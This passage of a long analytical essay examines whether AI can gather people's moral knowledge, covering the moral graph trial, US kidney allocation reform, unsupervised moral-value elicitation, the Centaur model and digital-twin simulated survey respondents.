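"Follow her wishes" scores 1 + 0.85 × (1 + 1), or 2.7, and "find out what she dreads" scores 1 + 0.85 × 2.7, or about 3.3. Safety would win a vote, and "follow her wishes" would win a count of arrows. "Find out what she dreads" ranks first under PageRank, although only eight people named it, because its arrow comes from "follow her wishes", which has two arrows pointing to it.

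Nobody in the example compared the winner with safety directly. The score relies on the assumption that if the second value is wiser than the first and the third is wiser than the second, the third is also wiser than the first. Klingefjord and colleagues think this holds for at least one step and that longer chains need more research.

Majorities also keep much of their power, because they decide whether each arrow is drawn. If most participants had never looked after a parent and did not see why her dread mattered, the last arrow would be missing. The eight people's value would then score 1, the same as values that nobody judged wiser than any other.

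### The trial with 500 Americans

Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method on 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three deliberately divisive questions. One was the abortion question, another came from a parent whose ten-year-old would not do his homework, and the third asked for a description of the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Half of the participants finished within 15 minutes, and 97% ended up with a card. The graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, and the arrows formed only one small loop.

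Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt the process had represented them well. The researchers also showed people their own value beside one others had judged wiser and one others had judged less wise, and 89% thought their value's position was fair. Participants rated the process higher than people rated two Polis consultations the researchers ran for comparison.

These figures are high for such divisive subjects, but they measure satisfaction with the process. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, a 2023 report on the same trial by the group behind the method, points out that nobody had used a chatbot trained on the graph, and predicts that satisfaction would fall once the graph had consequences. An appendix to the 2024 paper also describes the 89% as people who endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. That goes beyond what the question asked, since someone can think a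 process was fair and still prefer their own value.

The 2023 report also stresses that Republicans and Democrats agreed about which values the chatbot should use, although they disagreed about abortion. Of 71 possible arrows with enough votes, the researchers dropped only two because participants disagreed about their direction.

Some of this agreement comes from a definition of values that excludes rules and ideological positions. Klingefjord and colleagues regard many conflicts as illusory because one side has offered a slogan, and they look for the value behind it. But someone who believes that abortion is murder means it as a moral claim, and if it were true, it would matter more to the girl's question than anything on the cards. The method sets this claim aside without refuting it, which may be reasonable for a chatbot advising people who will decide for themselves, but a parliament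 writing an abortion law has to take a position on it.

The paper includes the full interview with a participant who opened by calling abortion murder. Her card, "Religious Adherence", said that ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. She replied that this should apply only to Christians, since encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The interviewer told her that the card would not guide conversations with all users, although the purpose of the graph was to shape a chatbot for everyone. When it asked again, she approved the card, "but only with fellow Christians". The interviewer thanked her and moved on, and the card still left out the condition she had stated three times.

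The trial also leaves it unclear how specific the cards are. When participants chose values that would be wise to apply to their question, they picked cards from the other two questions about as often (38.3% of the time) as cards from their own (38.2%). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values carry over to new situations. It could also mean that many cards are too general to belong to any situation, which was their complaint about Polis. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations, partly because the system showed people cards similar to their own.

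### Values from people with experience

The most interesting claim for the moral knowledge problem is that values from people with relevant experience often rose to the top of the graph, although nobody had chosen any experts. If so, a central body could use expert moral knowledge without first identifying the experts, which Hayek considered the hard part.

To test this, the researchers used a language model to find the 60 abortion interviews in which the participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. These interviews contained 20 different values. The most common was "Informed Autonomy", which appeared in 22% of the interviews (about 13). As the researchers added more participants' judgements, this value rose to the top of the PageRank scores but fell slightly in a count of direct votes.

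This shows that the scoring rule can promote a value that a plain vote would have passed over, but one value on one question is weak support for the word "often". The result also does not show that the value came from experience, because autonomy is a familiar ideal in the United States, and people who had never faced the choice could have named and recognised it just as easily. A better test would follow all 20 values and compare them with values that only people without the experience had named.

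The woman with the "Religious Adherence" card had once thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion, so she may well count as an expert by the researchers' test. She told the interviewer that she had since matured in her faith and was no longer pro-choice. From her point of view, this is the kind of gain that Taylor described. Yet participants judged her value less wise than "Faith-anchored personal growth", which puts more weight on a person's own conscience and relationship with their faith. People learn different things from experience, and the moral graph relies on other participants' judgments to choose among those lessons.

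### What people say they attend to

A card records what a person says they pay attention to, and they may be wrong about this. The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued that people are largely unaware of why they choose as they do and make up explanations afterwards.

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) found that people know more than this. Participants chose 100 times between two homes to rent or two films to watch, which differed in nine attributes, such as a home's size and the traffic nearby. They then reported how much each attribute had mattered to them. The average correlation between these reports and the weights that best explained their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Participants were also more accurate than observers who had seen all their choices, so they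 seem to have had some direct knowledge of how they chose.

This is encouraging for interviews about values, but Morris and colleagues gave people an easier task. They listed the nine things that could matter and asked about them straight after the choices. The chatbot asks people to recall a choice that may be years old and work out for themselves what mattered. People also have more reason to flatter themselves when they describe their values. They have little reason to hide a preference for large kitchens, but someone who visited a sick uncle partly because her cousins would notice may put only his loneliness on her card.

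Participants' approval of their cards does not prove that the cards are accurate either. In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang 2026), 20 people chatted with a bot for about a month and then examined an AI system's account of their values. By the end, 13 were convinced that AI can understand human values. But the system predicted their answers to a standard values questionnaire only moderately well, overestimating how much they cared about self-direction and underestimating how much they cared about tradition. Yun and colleagues warn that a persuasive explanation can convince people even if it is inaccurate.

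The direct test would give people new dilemmas some weeks after the interview and check whether their cards predict what they choose. If the cards predicted this less well than the person's age and religion did, they would be of little use as a record of tacit knowledge, however much people liked them.

### Recognising wisdom in a story

Recognising a wise value is easier than having it. A father may agree that curiosity is wiser than discipline and still not know what to do when his son shuts the bedroom door. This is only partly a problem for a central body, which needs people's help only to choose among values. But the body must also put the chosen value into practice, and a card may not help much with that. For example, one line on the curiosity card refers to moments when the user's eyes light up, which a chatbot that receives only text cannot detect.

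Another difficulty is that the definition of wisdom concerns someone who has learned to choose by the new value, whereas participants only read about fictional people. Many of them therefore had to guess what it would be like to live by a value, and some moral knowledge may come only from living by it.

The stories were also written to persuade. GPT-4 was told to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so the narrator always ends up better off. GPT-4 could presumably write an equally appealing story about a teenager who drifts from hobby to hobby until a strict coach teaches her to practise. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports an experiment in which ChatGPT's advice changed people's views on whether to sacrifice one life to save five, even when it came without an argument, and a story offers much more than bare advice.

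Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's biases could affect the results and that nobody knows how far a convincing story can sway people. If the model had the bias towards self-direction that Yun and colleagues found, it might write better stories about autonomy than about religious duty. The researchers could check this by having the model argue for each pair of values in both directions and keeping only the arrows that hold up both ways. For future work, they suggest using true accounts from participants' lives. That would be an improvement, because people would then be judging what somebody had learned. It would also allow accounts like that of the woman who had changed her mind about abortion.

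### Clearer, or different

According to the 2023 report, 71% of participants said the process had clarified their thinking. The chatbot may have elicited values they already had or helped to generate new ones. For example, a man who has always told his children to respect their elders may never have thought about why until the chatbot asked him, and he may be forming his answer during the interview.

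If interviews generate values, the method does more than a questionnaire can, because people do some of the thinking that leads to their moral views during the interview. But the chatbot then influences the result. It sums up each answer before asking the next question, and someone who is unsure may accept the summary. Edelman and colleagues criticize other methods for this, writing that after a long dialogue with an AI system it becomes hard to tell what users would have said unprompted from what they merely accepted. The same is true of an interview that ends with the chatbot presenting a card.

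A second interview, with a different model a month later, could help distinguish these explanations. If the person arrived at much the same card, the value is probably hers. If the cards differed but she said both were clarifying, a central body would have learned more about the interviewers than about her.

### Thick models of value

*Full-Stack Alignment* turns the approach into a general programme for AI systems and for institutions such as markets and governments. Edelman and colleagues criticise two common ways of representing what people care about. One is to rank preferences, which cannot distinguish a man who scrolls through his phone all evening because he enjoys it from one who can't stop. The other is to use plain text, such as an instruction to be helpful. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, the instruction does not settle whether helping means giving the answers,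 refusing, or explaining the ideas.

Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which set rules for what can count as a value and how values relate to one another. Values cards are their main example. They compare these rules to a grammar, which constrains how people speak without telling them what to say. The comparison is only partly right, because a grammar lets people say that abortion is murder, while the interviewer in the trial treated this claim as a sign of some other value underneath. Their proposal also includes shared norms, so a fuller model might include such a claim, but it would then have to deal with the disagreement that the moral graph avoided.

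The most ambitious application is to government. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment* describes AI representatives that would know their constituents' values and negotiate for them in real time. If a company's AI system planned a project that would displace thousands of people, their representatives could respond before construction began. The representatives would have to infer their constituents' views of the project from cards about other matters. Edelman and colleagues list as open questions whether values from such interviews can reliably guide an AI agent and whether the method works for larger and more diverse populations. They describe the whole approach as "still mostly theoretical".

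### What happened after the trial

In 2023 the Meaning Alignment Institute planned a worldwide run with 100 questions, followed by a version of ChatGPT trained on the results and a test of whether people preferred it. According to the 2024 paper, work on a larger graph was under way. The institute's list of posts, which runs to February 2026, includes no such trial. In *Wise AI*, the grant page for the next step, Klingefjord promised a trained model, a dataset, a paper and an evaluation by paid workers, but the final report on that page gives no results.

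The Meaning Alignment Institute did release a small model, *WiseLLama-8B*, in 2024. It shows users which considerations each part of an answer rests on. But it was trained on synthetic conversations rather than interviews with people, and it has no accompanying paper, so it cannot show whether the public's values make a chatbot wiser. In the institute's *Model Integrity and Character*, from February 2026, Klingefjord praised Anthropic's new constitution for describing a character instead of listing rules. A company wrote that document, so even one of the method's inventors seems to think that good guidance for a model can come from other sources.

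The lack of a trained model matters most for correcting the graph. The 2023 plan was to let users say which values they wished the chatbot had used when they thought it had handled a case badly, and to update the graph accordingly. The man whose mother would not leave home could then have reported, six months after following the advice, that she was safe and miserable. The trial stopped before anyone received advice, so it produced no such reports.

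The institute has since turned to markets. The *Meaning Economy Proposal* describes an intermediary that would buy on behalf of many customers and pay sellers according to the good they do, measured partly through AI interviews. A care home with miserable residents would lose money even if its beds were full. This would be closer than anything in the original method to the way losses correct a firm, if residents felt free to tell the interviewer the truth.

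## Kidney allocation by public consultation and by models of moral judgment

The trial of the moral graph stopped before its values guided any real decision. But American hospitals apply a moral rule every day when they decide who receives a kidney from a dead donor, and patients and doctors spent about a decade arguing over what that rule should be. Researchers have since tried to answer the same question faster by asking people to choose between imaginary patients and training models to reproduce the choices.

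### The old rules and the first plan

In July 2012, 92,696 Americans were waiting for a kidney. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the national waiting list, ranked them mainly by how long they had been on it. OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System* (2012) describes the drawbacks of this ranking. Some patients cannot survive as long a wait as others. Kidneys likely to last a long time often went to people with few years left, while younger patients received short-lived ones and later needed another.

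The list also favoured people with good access to doctors, because waiting time began only when a doctor added a patient to the list. *Voices in the Code* (Hendrix, 2023) transcribes a panel where the scholar David Robinson, who wrote a history of the reform, discussed this. Kidney failure is three to four times as common among black Americans as among white Americans, but white patients tended to join the list earlier in their illness.

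OPTN's board ordered a review in 2003. The resulting plan would have given each kidney to the patient who stood to gain the most years of life from a transplant, compared with staying on dialysis, in which a machine cleans the blood. In the Russell Sage Foundation interview *RSF Author David G. Robinson Discusses His New Book*, Robinson says the plan was especially popular with doctors because they valued every year of life equally.

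At a public meeting in Dallas in February 2007, officials presented a forecast of the plan's effects. The share of kidneys going to people in their twenties would rise from 7% to 23%, and the share going to people in their fifties would fall by about half. One speaker was Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer with polycystic kidney disease, an inherited illness that destroys the kidneys over decades. Grawe, who ran marathons and had looked after himself, argued that the plan would punish him for not having needed a kidney when he was younger. The forecast already showed that older patients would lose out, but Grawe gave a reason for thinking this unfair, which a forecast could not do.

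### From 34,000 years of life to 8,000

OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise the National Kidney Allocation System* (2013), a presentation to the board, compares the main versions that the committee considered.

| Version | Years of life gained annually | Share of transplants to over-50s |
|---|---|---|
| Most years gained, with national sharing | 34,026 | 10% |
| Most years gained | 25,794 | 29% |
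| Age matching and longevity matching | 15,223 | 46% |
| Age matching | 14,044 | 45% |
| Longevity matching | 8,380 | 52% |

People over 50 made up 63% of the waiting list. Age matching would have favoured patients within 15 years of the donor's age, but the committee dropped it in 2011 after advice that it might count as age discrimination. Longevity matching, which OPTN adopted, offers the best fifth of kidneys first to the fifth of adults likely to live longest after a transplant. Waiting time still largely decides who gets the rest, but it now includes any time a patient spent on dialysis before joining the list. Patients whose immune systems would reject most donors' kidneys get extra priority.

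Tessler and colleagues, the DeepMind researchers, write that the resulting algorithm weighs ten variables. The ten variables, such as the donor's height and cause of death, measure only the quality of the kidney. A separate score ranks patients by age, years on dialysis, diabetes and any earlier transplant. For a patient over 25 with no diabetes and no earlier transplant, it is

score = 0.047 × (age − 25) + 0.315 × ln(years on dialysis + 1)

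plus 0.13 for anyone not yet on dialysis. A low score predicts a long life. A 50-year-old who has not started dialysis scores 1.31, much the same as a 40-year-old who has been on it for five years (1.27), and both would have ranked in the top fifth. No one over 55 on the list at the time did, however healthy, so the new rules met Grawe's objection only in part.

Their figure of 20 years for the whole process also seems wrong. The review began in 2003 and the new rules took effect in late 2014, about eleven years later. The figure may come from OPTN's description of the old system as more than 20 years old.

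### What people noticed in a concrete draft

Hospitals told the committee about a practical problem that a survey of values would have missed. If each kidney went to whoever would gain most from it, a patient's place in the queue would change from one kidney to the next. Many hospitals kept medical tests up to date only for patients near the top, and they objected that they would no longer know which patients to keep ready for a transplant.

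The 2012 draft drew 225 responses, of which 121 supported it and 96 opposed it, according to OPTN's *Interim Report to the Board of Directors* (2013). The draft abolished a rule that required a region to send back a kidney later if it had received certain kidneys from elsewhere. Commenters saw that a hospital could then accept a distant kidney for a patient who is very hard to match, find it unsuitable, and give it to another of its own patients without its region having to send one back. Nobody could have reported this trick in advance, because the change that made it worthwhile had not yet been made. People who knew how hospitals behave worked it out by reading the draft. The committee discussed penalties and later promised to monitor how often such kidneys failed to reach the intended patient.

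Another comment changed the rules directly. The draft introduced a new scale of kidney quality and required every patient to agree in advance to the lowest quality she would accept. Doctors replied that they did not yet understand the scale well enough to explain it, so the committee limited the requirement to the worst 15% of kidneys.

AI tools could collect comments like these, but only if officials first gave people a draft to criticise. People discussing on Polis what makes allocation fair would probably not have mentioned the trick with unsuitable kidneys.

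The consultation also overlooked some problems. Robinson found that the debate scarcely mentioned the arbitrary zones that made a patient's chances depend on where she lived, or the barriers to getting on the list at all. Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020) recounts how a 2017 lawsuit over lung allocation drew attention to the zones. The formula for kidney quality also rated kidneys from black donors lower until October 2024, when OPTN removed race and hepatitis C, leaving eight variables, according to HRSA's *Race and Hepatitis C Status No Longer Included in Calculation*. National Kidney Foundation's *A Kidney Transplant Equity Milestone* (2024) reports that more than 2,000 patient advocates had contacted OPTN about this.

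### Inferring values from choices

For its next reform, OPTN tried a quicker way to find out what people value. Larkin (2022) reports in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* that 431 people took part over eight weeks. They compared pairs of patients, such as a child and someone who had waited 10 to 15 years, and rated how strongly they preferred one over the other. Software turned the ratings into a weight for each feature. About 65% of participants worked in transplant hospitals, and only 10% were patients. One participant objected to choosing between a child and an adult likely to live long with the kidney, because a child would normally be expected to live even longer.

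Researchers who model moral judgments often give each feature of a patient a fixed weight, add up the weighted features, and predict that a person will choose the patient with the higher total. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) tested whether people decide this way by interviewing 20 members of the American public. Each participant said which features should count, then chose between the patients in three pairs and explained why. In the first pair, two features that the participant cared about conflicted. The other two pairs came from earlier research in which many people had changed their answers when they saw the same pair again. Participants split 14 to 6 on one of these and 12 to 8 on the other.

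Half of the participants used thresholds or otherwise departed from simple addition. One, for example, treated having one child and having two as the same, because losing a parent is terrible either way. Another gave waiting time more weight when the patients were alike in other respects. Some settled hard cases by a single feature, while others awarded points. A model with fixed weights cannot represent a threshold or a weight that depends on the other features.

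Twenty interviews cannot show how common each pattern is, and people may describe their own reasoning wrongly. More flexible models can also handle thresholds. Changes in people's views are a harder problem for any model. Six participants were unsure of their judgments, and four changed their opinions during the interview. One first said that a patient's working hours should not matter, then began to treat them as a sign of how good life would be after the transplant. A model trained on this person's first answer would accurately reproduce a view the person no longer held.

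### Equal choices, different reasons

Most participants thought waiting time should count but disagreed about why. Suppose Ruth believes whoever has waited longest should come first, while Daniel wants to help whoever has suffered longest on dialysis. They choose between patients who are otherwise alike.

| Patient A | Patient B | Ruth | Daniel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 years on the list, 7 on dialysis | 1 year on the list, 1 on dialysis | A | A |
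| 3 years on the list, 3 on dialysis | 5 years on the list, 5 on dialysis | B | B |
| 6 years on the list, 1 on dialysis | 2 years on the list, 7 on dialysis | A | B |

A model trained on the first two pairs would learn the same rule for both people and would be wrong about one of them on the third. A thousand more pairs in which time on the list equals time on dialysis would not help. The researchers could ask Ruth and Daniel for their reasons, or include pairs like the third, but they would first have to know that the two times can differ. OPTN's old rules would have ranked A first in the third pair, and its new rules rank B first.

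### People and language models

A central body could also put such choices to a language model. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, gave several models the same pairs of patients that earlier studies had put to people. When one patient was better placed in every respect, over 90% of people typically agreed on the choice, and the models made the same choice. In contested cases, people tended to put age ahead of drinking habits, but many models chose the lighter drinker over the younger patient. Two DeepSeek models chose the younger patient whatever else differed.

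People went against the majority choice in 17% of their answers, and the models did so in 0.2% to 6% of theirs. The comparison is hard to interpret because asking one model 60 times is more like questioning one person repeatedly than polling a crowd. The researchers therefore added the option of flipping a coin. People used it across most scenarios, but the models hardly ever did. Rewording this option, for example as "I need more information", made little difference for most models.

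Training improved the models' predictions of people's choices more than their predictions of indecision. The researchers trained four smaller models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people and tested them on ten more from each. The best model's accuracy rose from 58% to 77%, about the same as a simple decision tree. Some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable, since people do not always give the same answer twice. When a coin flip was an option, the trained models began to use it, but more than 60% of their coin flips came where people had made a choice, and they missed over 75% of the cases in which people were undecided.

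The newest model in the study, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025, went against the majority in 3.6% of its answers, slightly more often than the older GPT-4o (3.0%) but far less often than people did. Nobody seems to have published the same test on the much stronger models released since, which may behave differently.

Indecision is useful to a central body because it shows where a rule needs more facts, more argument or a lottery. If a model gives a confident answer in every case, officials cannot tell which parts of the rule people would dispute.

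### Where the eleven years went

Nobody has measured how much of the reform's time went to collecting knowledge, forming it and bargaining, but the dates suggest that collecting opinions took little of it. The comment period on the 2012 draft lasted 12 weeks, and the committee was reviewing the main themes a month later. Preparing the first plan took until 2007, and more than five years of argument and redrafting followed. The rules took effect over a year after the board received the final version in June 2013.

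During those five years of argument, people both formed views and bargained. Robinson found that participants gradually changed one another's beliefs about what would be fair, though he had expected public input to be a raw material, like coal, that officials would gather. In the bargaining, the committee accepted fewer total years of life gained from transplants to keep more kidneys for older patients, and it called the result a compromise.

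AI and faster computing could save the most time in the collecting. The committee ran just over 50 simulations of possible rules. Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues (2025), in *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy*, cut the time needed to simulate a year of allocation from over six hours to about 15 seconds, and presented results from 50,000 simulations. With a tool like that, people at the Dallas meeting could have tested alternatives on the spot. The committee could also have used a language model to look for objections to the plan before the meeting. Polycystic kidney disease is well known, so a current model would probably have flagged that the plan was hard on people like Grawe.

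Forming views would probably speed up less. People could get through more drafts in a year, but they would still need time to hear one another and reconsider. An AI mediator might find a compromise sooner, but it could not change the law on age discrimination or make patients' groups accept the compromise.

The next reform stalled even though it already had the survey and the fast simulations. According to OPTN's *Kidney Committee Meeting Summary* (2025), the federal agency that oversees OPTN paused the work in July 2025 until OPTN had dealt with kidneys allocated outside the official order. These kidneys accounted for 22.6% of transplants from deceased donors in 2024 (ConsultantLive, *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?*). In January 2026, OPTN (2026) described its proposals for dealing with them as still conceptual.

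## Simulated respondents and AI delegates built from people's records

The models in the kidney studies learned from choices that researchers had asked people to make. Language models train on far more material, including apologies, quarrels, advice columns and court judgments that people wrote for their own purposes. They may therefore have picked up moral knowledge that nobody could have reported to an interviewer. If so, a central body could consult a model instead of asking people many of its questions.

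### Knowledge that may already be in the model

The Cosmos Institute quotes Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, as arguing that AI, unlike any person or group, "can embody the preferences and knowledge of many or even all humans".

Text can contain tacit knowledge that nobody reports. The nurse who cannot explain how she senses a patient's fear may have messaged her sister that an old man kept folding the edge of his blanket and cried when his daughter left, without meaning the folding as a sign of fear. If thousands of people have written such remarks, a model trained to predict text can learn to connect the folding with the crying, even if no writer stated the connection.

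The AI company Thinking Machines takes the opposite view. Cafe Hayek (2026), an economics blog, quotes a Wall Street Journal passage in which the company calls productive knowledge "tacit, local, fleeting" and concludes that a centralised intelligence faces the same difficulty as a central planner. This is right about fleeting knowledge, since a model trained last year can't contain what the nurse noticed this morning. But the model could lack that fact and still have learned a good deal about what frightened people generally do, just as a nurse new to the ward has skill but doesn't yet know the patients.

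The Cosmos Institute objects that somebody has to choose what to record. This objection is weaker for messages and diaries than for a bank's files, because nobody gave the writers a form to fill in. The institute also argues that a system can find patterns within its existing categories but will not detect when those categories fail. Tests that use existing questions cannot settle whether this is true, but they can show how well a model has learned the judgments people already make.

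### Moral judgments without human labels

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, looked for such judgments in base models, which have been trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. Researchers who want a model to sort acts into right and wrong usually give it human-labelled examples. Alizadeh and colleagues instead used Internal Coherence Maximization, an algorithm that needs no human labels.

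The algorithm begins by labelling a few claims "true" or "false" at random. It then proposes labels for other claims, revises earlier ones, and mostly keeps the changes that raise a score:

score = the sum, over all claims, of log P(label | claim, all other labelled claims) − a penalty for contradictions

Suppose the algorithm has labelled as true the claims that it is rude to keep a friend waiting for an hour and that it is rude to cancel a dinner by not turning up. The next claim is that it is polite to quit a job with no notice. Given the other labels, the model might put the chance that this claim is false at 90%. Labelling it false then adds ln 0.9, or −0.11, to the score, and labelling it true adds ln 0.1, or −2.30. The algorithm chooses "false" because it gives the higher score, and in this way it keeps the labels that best predict one another.

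The researchers compared the labels with 2,024 judgments from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million crowdsourced moral judgments. For all four models, the labels matched the crowd's at least 81% of the time, and more often than their chatbot versions did. On a separate set of questions about everyday morality, agreement rose from 65% to 86% for one small model and from 67% to 96% for another. Questions about which of two events was more pleasant were harder, and the first of those models improved only from 52% to 60%. All four models are well behind current ones, so these figures are not a limit on what the method can do.

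"Accuracy" here means agreement with the crowd. The everyday-morality questions also exclude ambiguous cases and include only those on which most of the American, Canadian and British workers agreed. The models therefore contain a good record of what many English speakers find obvious, which those people could have reported if asked.

People could not have reported a rule that produces their judgments. In one test item, someone who should be preparing for a meeting says they are not in the mood. Nearly everyone can see that this is a poor excuse, but nobody can write down a complete rule for telling good excuses from poor ones. A model that sorts new excuses much as people do has acquired something like their unspoken skill. This is evidence for the hopeful claim, but only for easy cases.

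The method rewards coherence, so it could also reward a consistent set of prejudices. To check for this, Alizadeh and colleagues had the models judge 8,094 statements that a particular group has a particular human right. The new method gave the wrong answer in 4.1% of cases, compared with about 10% for the chatbots and 12% for the base models. Errors were much rarer when the statements said the group *should* have the right.

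Some of the answers counted as errors may have described how people are treated rather than how they should be. A model's rejection of the statement that poor people have the right to own property may reflect conditions in a country where they cannot exercise that right. Written records show both how people treat one another and how they think they should. Eliciting moral knowledge from a model requires questions that draw only on the second, and a small change of wording can determine which one the answer reflects.

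### Centaur and the prediction of choices

Records of what people did may contain knowledge that their writing does not. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a model called Centaur on text versions of 160 psychology experiments in which about 60,000 people had made more than 10 million choices. They started from Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, and trained it to predict what each participant did next.

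The researchers held back a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur gave the choice a person made a typical probability of about 64%, compared with about 56% for Llama without the extra training and 57% for models that psychologists had designed for the particular tasks. These percentages are converted from the researchers' own measure. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

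Centaur also predicted behaviour well in experiments unlike those in its training. In one task, participants normally send spaceships to planets in search of treasure, and Centaur still predicted their choices when the story was about magic carpets. It also did well on a gambling task with three options, after training on similar tasks with two. It did well on logic questions too, which the researchers had left out of its training entirely. In six further kinds of task, including moral decisions, Centaur predicted behaviour more reliably than models without the training.

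Centaur learned from people's choices alone to predict how they weigh a slot machine that has paid well against one they have barely tried. Few gamblers could explain how they do this, so the result shows again that a machine can learn a skill from people who cannot describe it. But most of Centaur's training came from tasks about gambling, memory and learning. In the main tests, it was also given a participant's earlier responses in the same experiment, whereas a central body would often have to predict what people think about a question they have never faced.

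### One person's answers

A simulated respondent is a model that predicts what a person or group would say or choose. Researchers call it a digital twin when it stands for one real individual. The best-known test is in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer spent roughly two hours asking each of 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions. The participants also answered surveys, played games for money and took part in five experiments, then repeated these measures two weeks later.

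*Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the original result's well-known "85% accuracy" meant the simulations matched people's answers 85% as often as people matched their own earlier answers, not that 85% of predictions were correct. Park and colleagues have since rerun the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5. Their latest figures show how often predictions matched people's answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes.

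| Basis of the prediction | Matching answers |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Age, race, politics and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% |
| Two-hour interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

Basic facts about a person were barely more useful than assuming everyone gives the most common answer. The interview and surveys together closed about two thirds of the remaining gap to people's own consistency. A smaller open model did even better, at 75.2%, after training on other participants' answers to the same questions.

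Participants stated the answer to about one question in ten outright in their interviews, and gave grounds for inferring it in about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. When the researchers replaced the transcripts with bullet points that kept the facts but not the participants' way of talking, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%. The simulations thus relied mainly on what people said rather than how they said it. They are a good way to get more out of explicit answers, but they provide only weak evidence that such simulations capture tacit knowledge.

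Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built digital twins of people who had each answered more than 500 questions, then invited the same people back for 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. The same twins had done well in an earlier test, where, according to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), their accuracy was about 88% of people's consistency with their own earlier answers.

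In the new studies, Peng and colleagues measured accuracy by how close a twin's answer was to the person's. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one step on a six-step range and scores 0.83. The twins averaged 0.748 and simulations given only basic facts about a person averaged 0.746, so the five hundred answers added almost nothing. A model given no information about the person averaged 0.734, and random answers averaged 0.629.

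The twins did pick up some individual differences. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, which measures whether the twins of people who gave higher answers also gave higher answers, averaged 0.20 for the full twins, 0.15 for those based on basic facts and 0.08 for the model without personal information. These correlations are too weak for a central body to rely on them to tell what one person would say. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found a similar pattern in personality tests, where a model can get a low average error by guessing that everyone is near the middle.

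Newer models may partly avoid this failure. Park and colleagues repeated some of the checks with Claude Opus 5.5. A simulation based on basic facts about a person agreed with a generic simulation 75% of the time and with the real person 61% of the time, much as Peng and colleagues would have expected. A simulation based on the person's interview and surveys agreed with the person 73% of the time and with the generic simulation 64% of the time.

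But the questions also differed. Park and colleagues asked mostly about politics, religion, family and institutions, which are close to what the interviews and surveys had covered, while Peng and colleagues put people in new situations. Rerunning the 19 studies with a current model would show how much of the better result comes from the model and how much from more familiar questions. A new moral question would probably be more like the situations Peng and colleagues used, which were the harder test.

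### Groups

A council can estimate how many residents would accept a rule without predicting each resident's answer correctly, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Recent models make such estimates well. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) compares predicted and real answers using total variation distance, the share of people who would have to switch answers to make the two distributions match. On new questions, after seeing a few examples, Claude Opus 5.5 was off by 0.033, or about three people in a hundred. A model small enough to run on a laptop was off by 0.047.

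The model succeeded partly because groups within a country often answer alike. In another comparison, the laptop model's error was 0.045, while giving every group the national figure produced an error of 0.056. The model did capture some differences between groups. It predicted their direction correctly 84% of the time, against 77% for a statistical model based on demographics. But a reader who saw only the small error would overestimate how well it could predict the answers of a specific group, such as older Portuguese women.

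Results for individuals and groups can differ even in the same data. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used Dutch survey panel members' answers from before 2023 to build personas of them, then tested the personas against the same people's later answers. The personas brought the predicted distributions closer to the real ones, especially for stable attributes and values. But they still predicted individuals poorly and did not reproduce how people's answers to different questions were related.

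That last failure could badly mislead a central body. In Park and colleagues' data, the correlation between people's real attitudes and their political ideology averaged 0.26. It was 0.57 in simulations based on basic facts and 0.38 in those that also used interviews and surveys. Simulated answers to each question also varied less than real ones. The first kind of simulation showed 70% of the true spread, and the second showed 87%. A council that polled simulated residents would see a town more neatly divided by politics than the real one. It would meet fewer people like a conservative landlord who wants stricter rules on damp because he grew up in a damp flat, and such people often know something their political allies don't.

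The twins' averages can also be wrong. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the average twin answer differed from the average human answer by about a third of a standard deviation. They calculate that a council would get a similarly accurate average by surveying roughly ten randomly chosen people. For an ordinary local question, that would be cheaper than building the twins.

Simulations also tend to exaggerate how strongly people respond to changes. One of the five experiments in Park and colleagues' study tested how much a person's intentions affect the blame others assign. Across all five, the typical simulated effect was 8.2 times the real one when the simulations used only basic facts, and 4.9 times when they used interviews and surveys. The simulations ranked the effects in nearly the right order. A ministry could therefore use them to choose which of several organ donation leaflets to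 try first, but it should not rely on them to predict how many donors the leaflet would bring.

### Values that cost money

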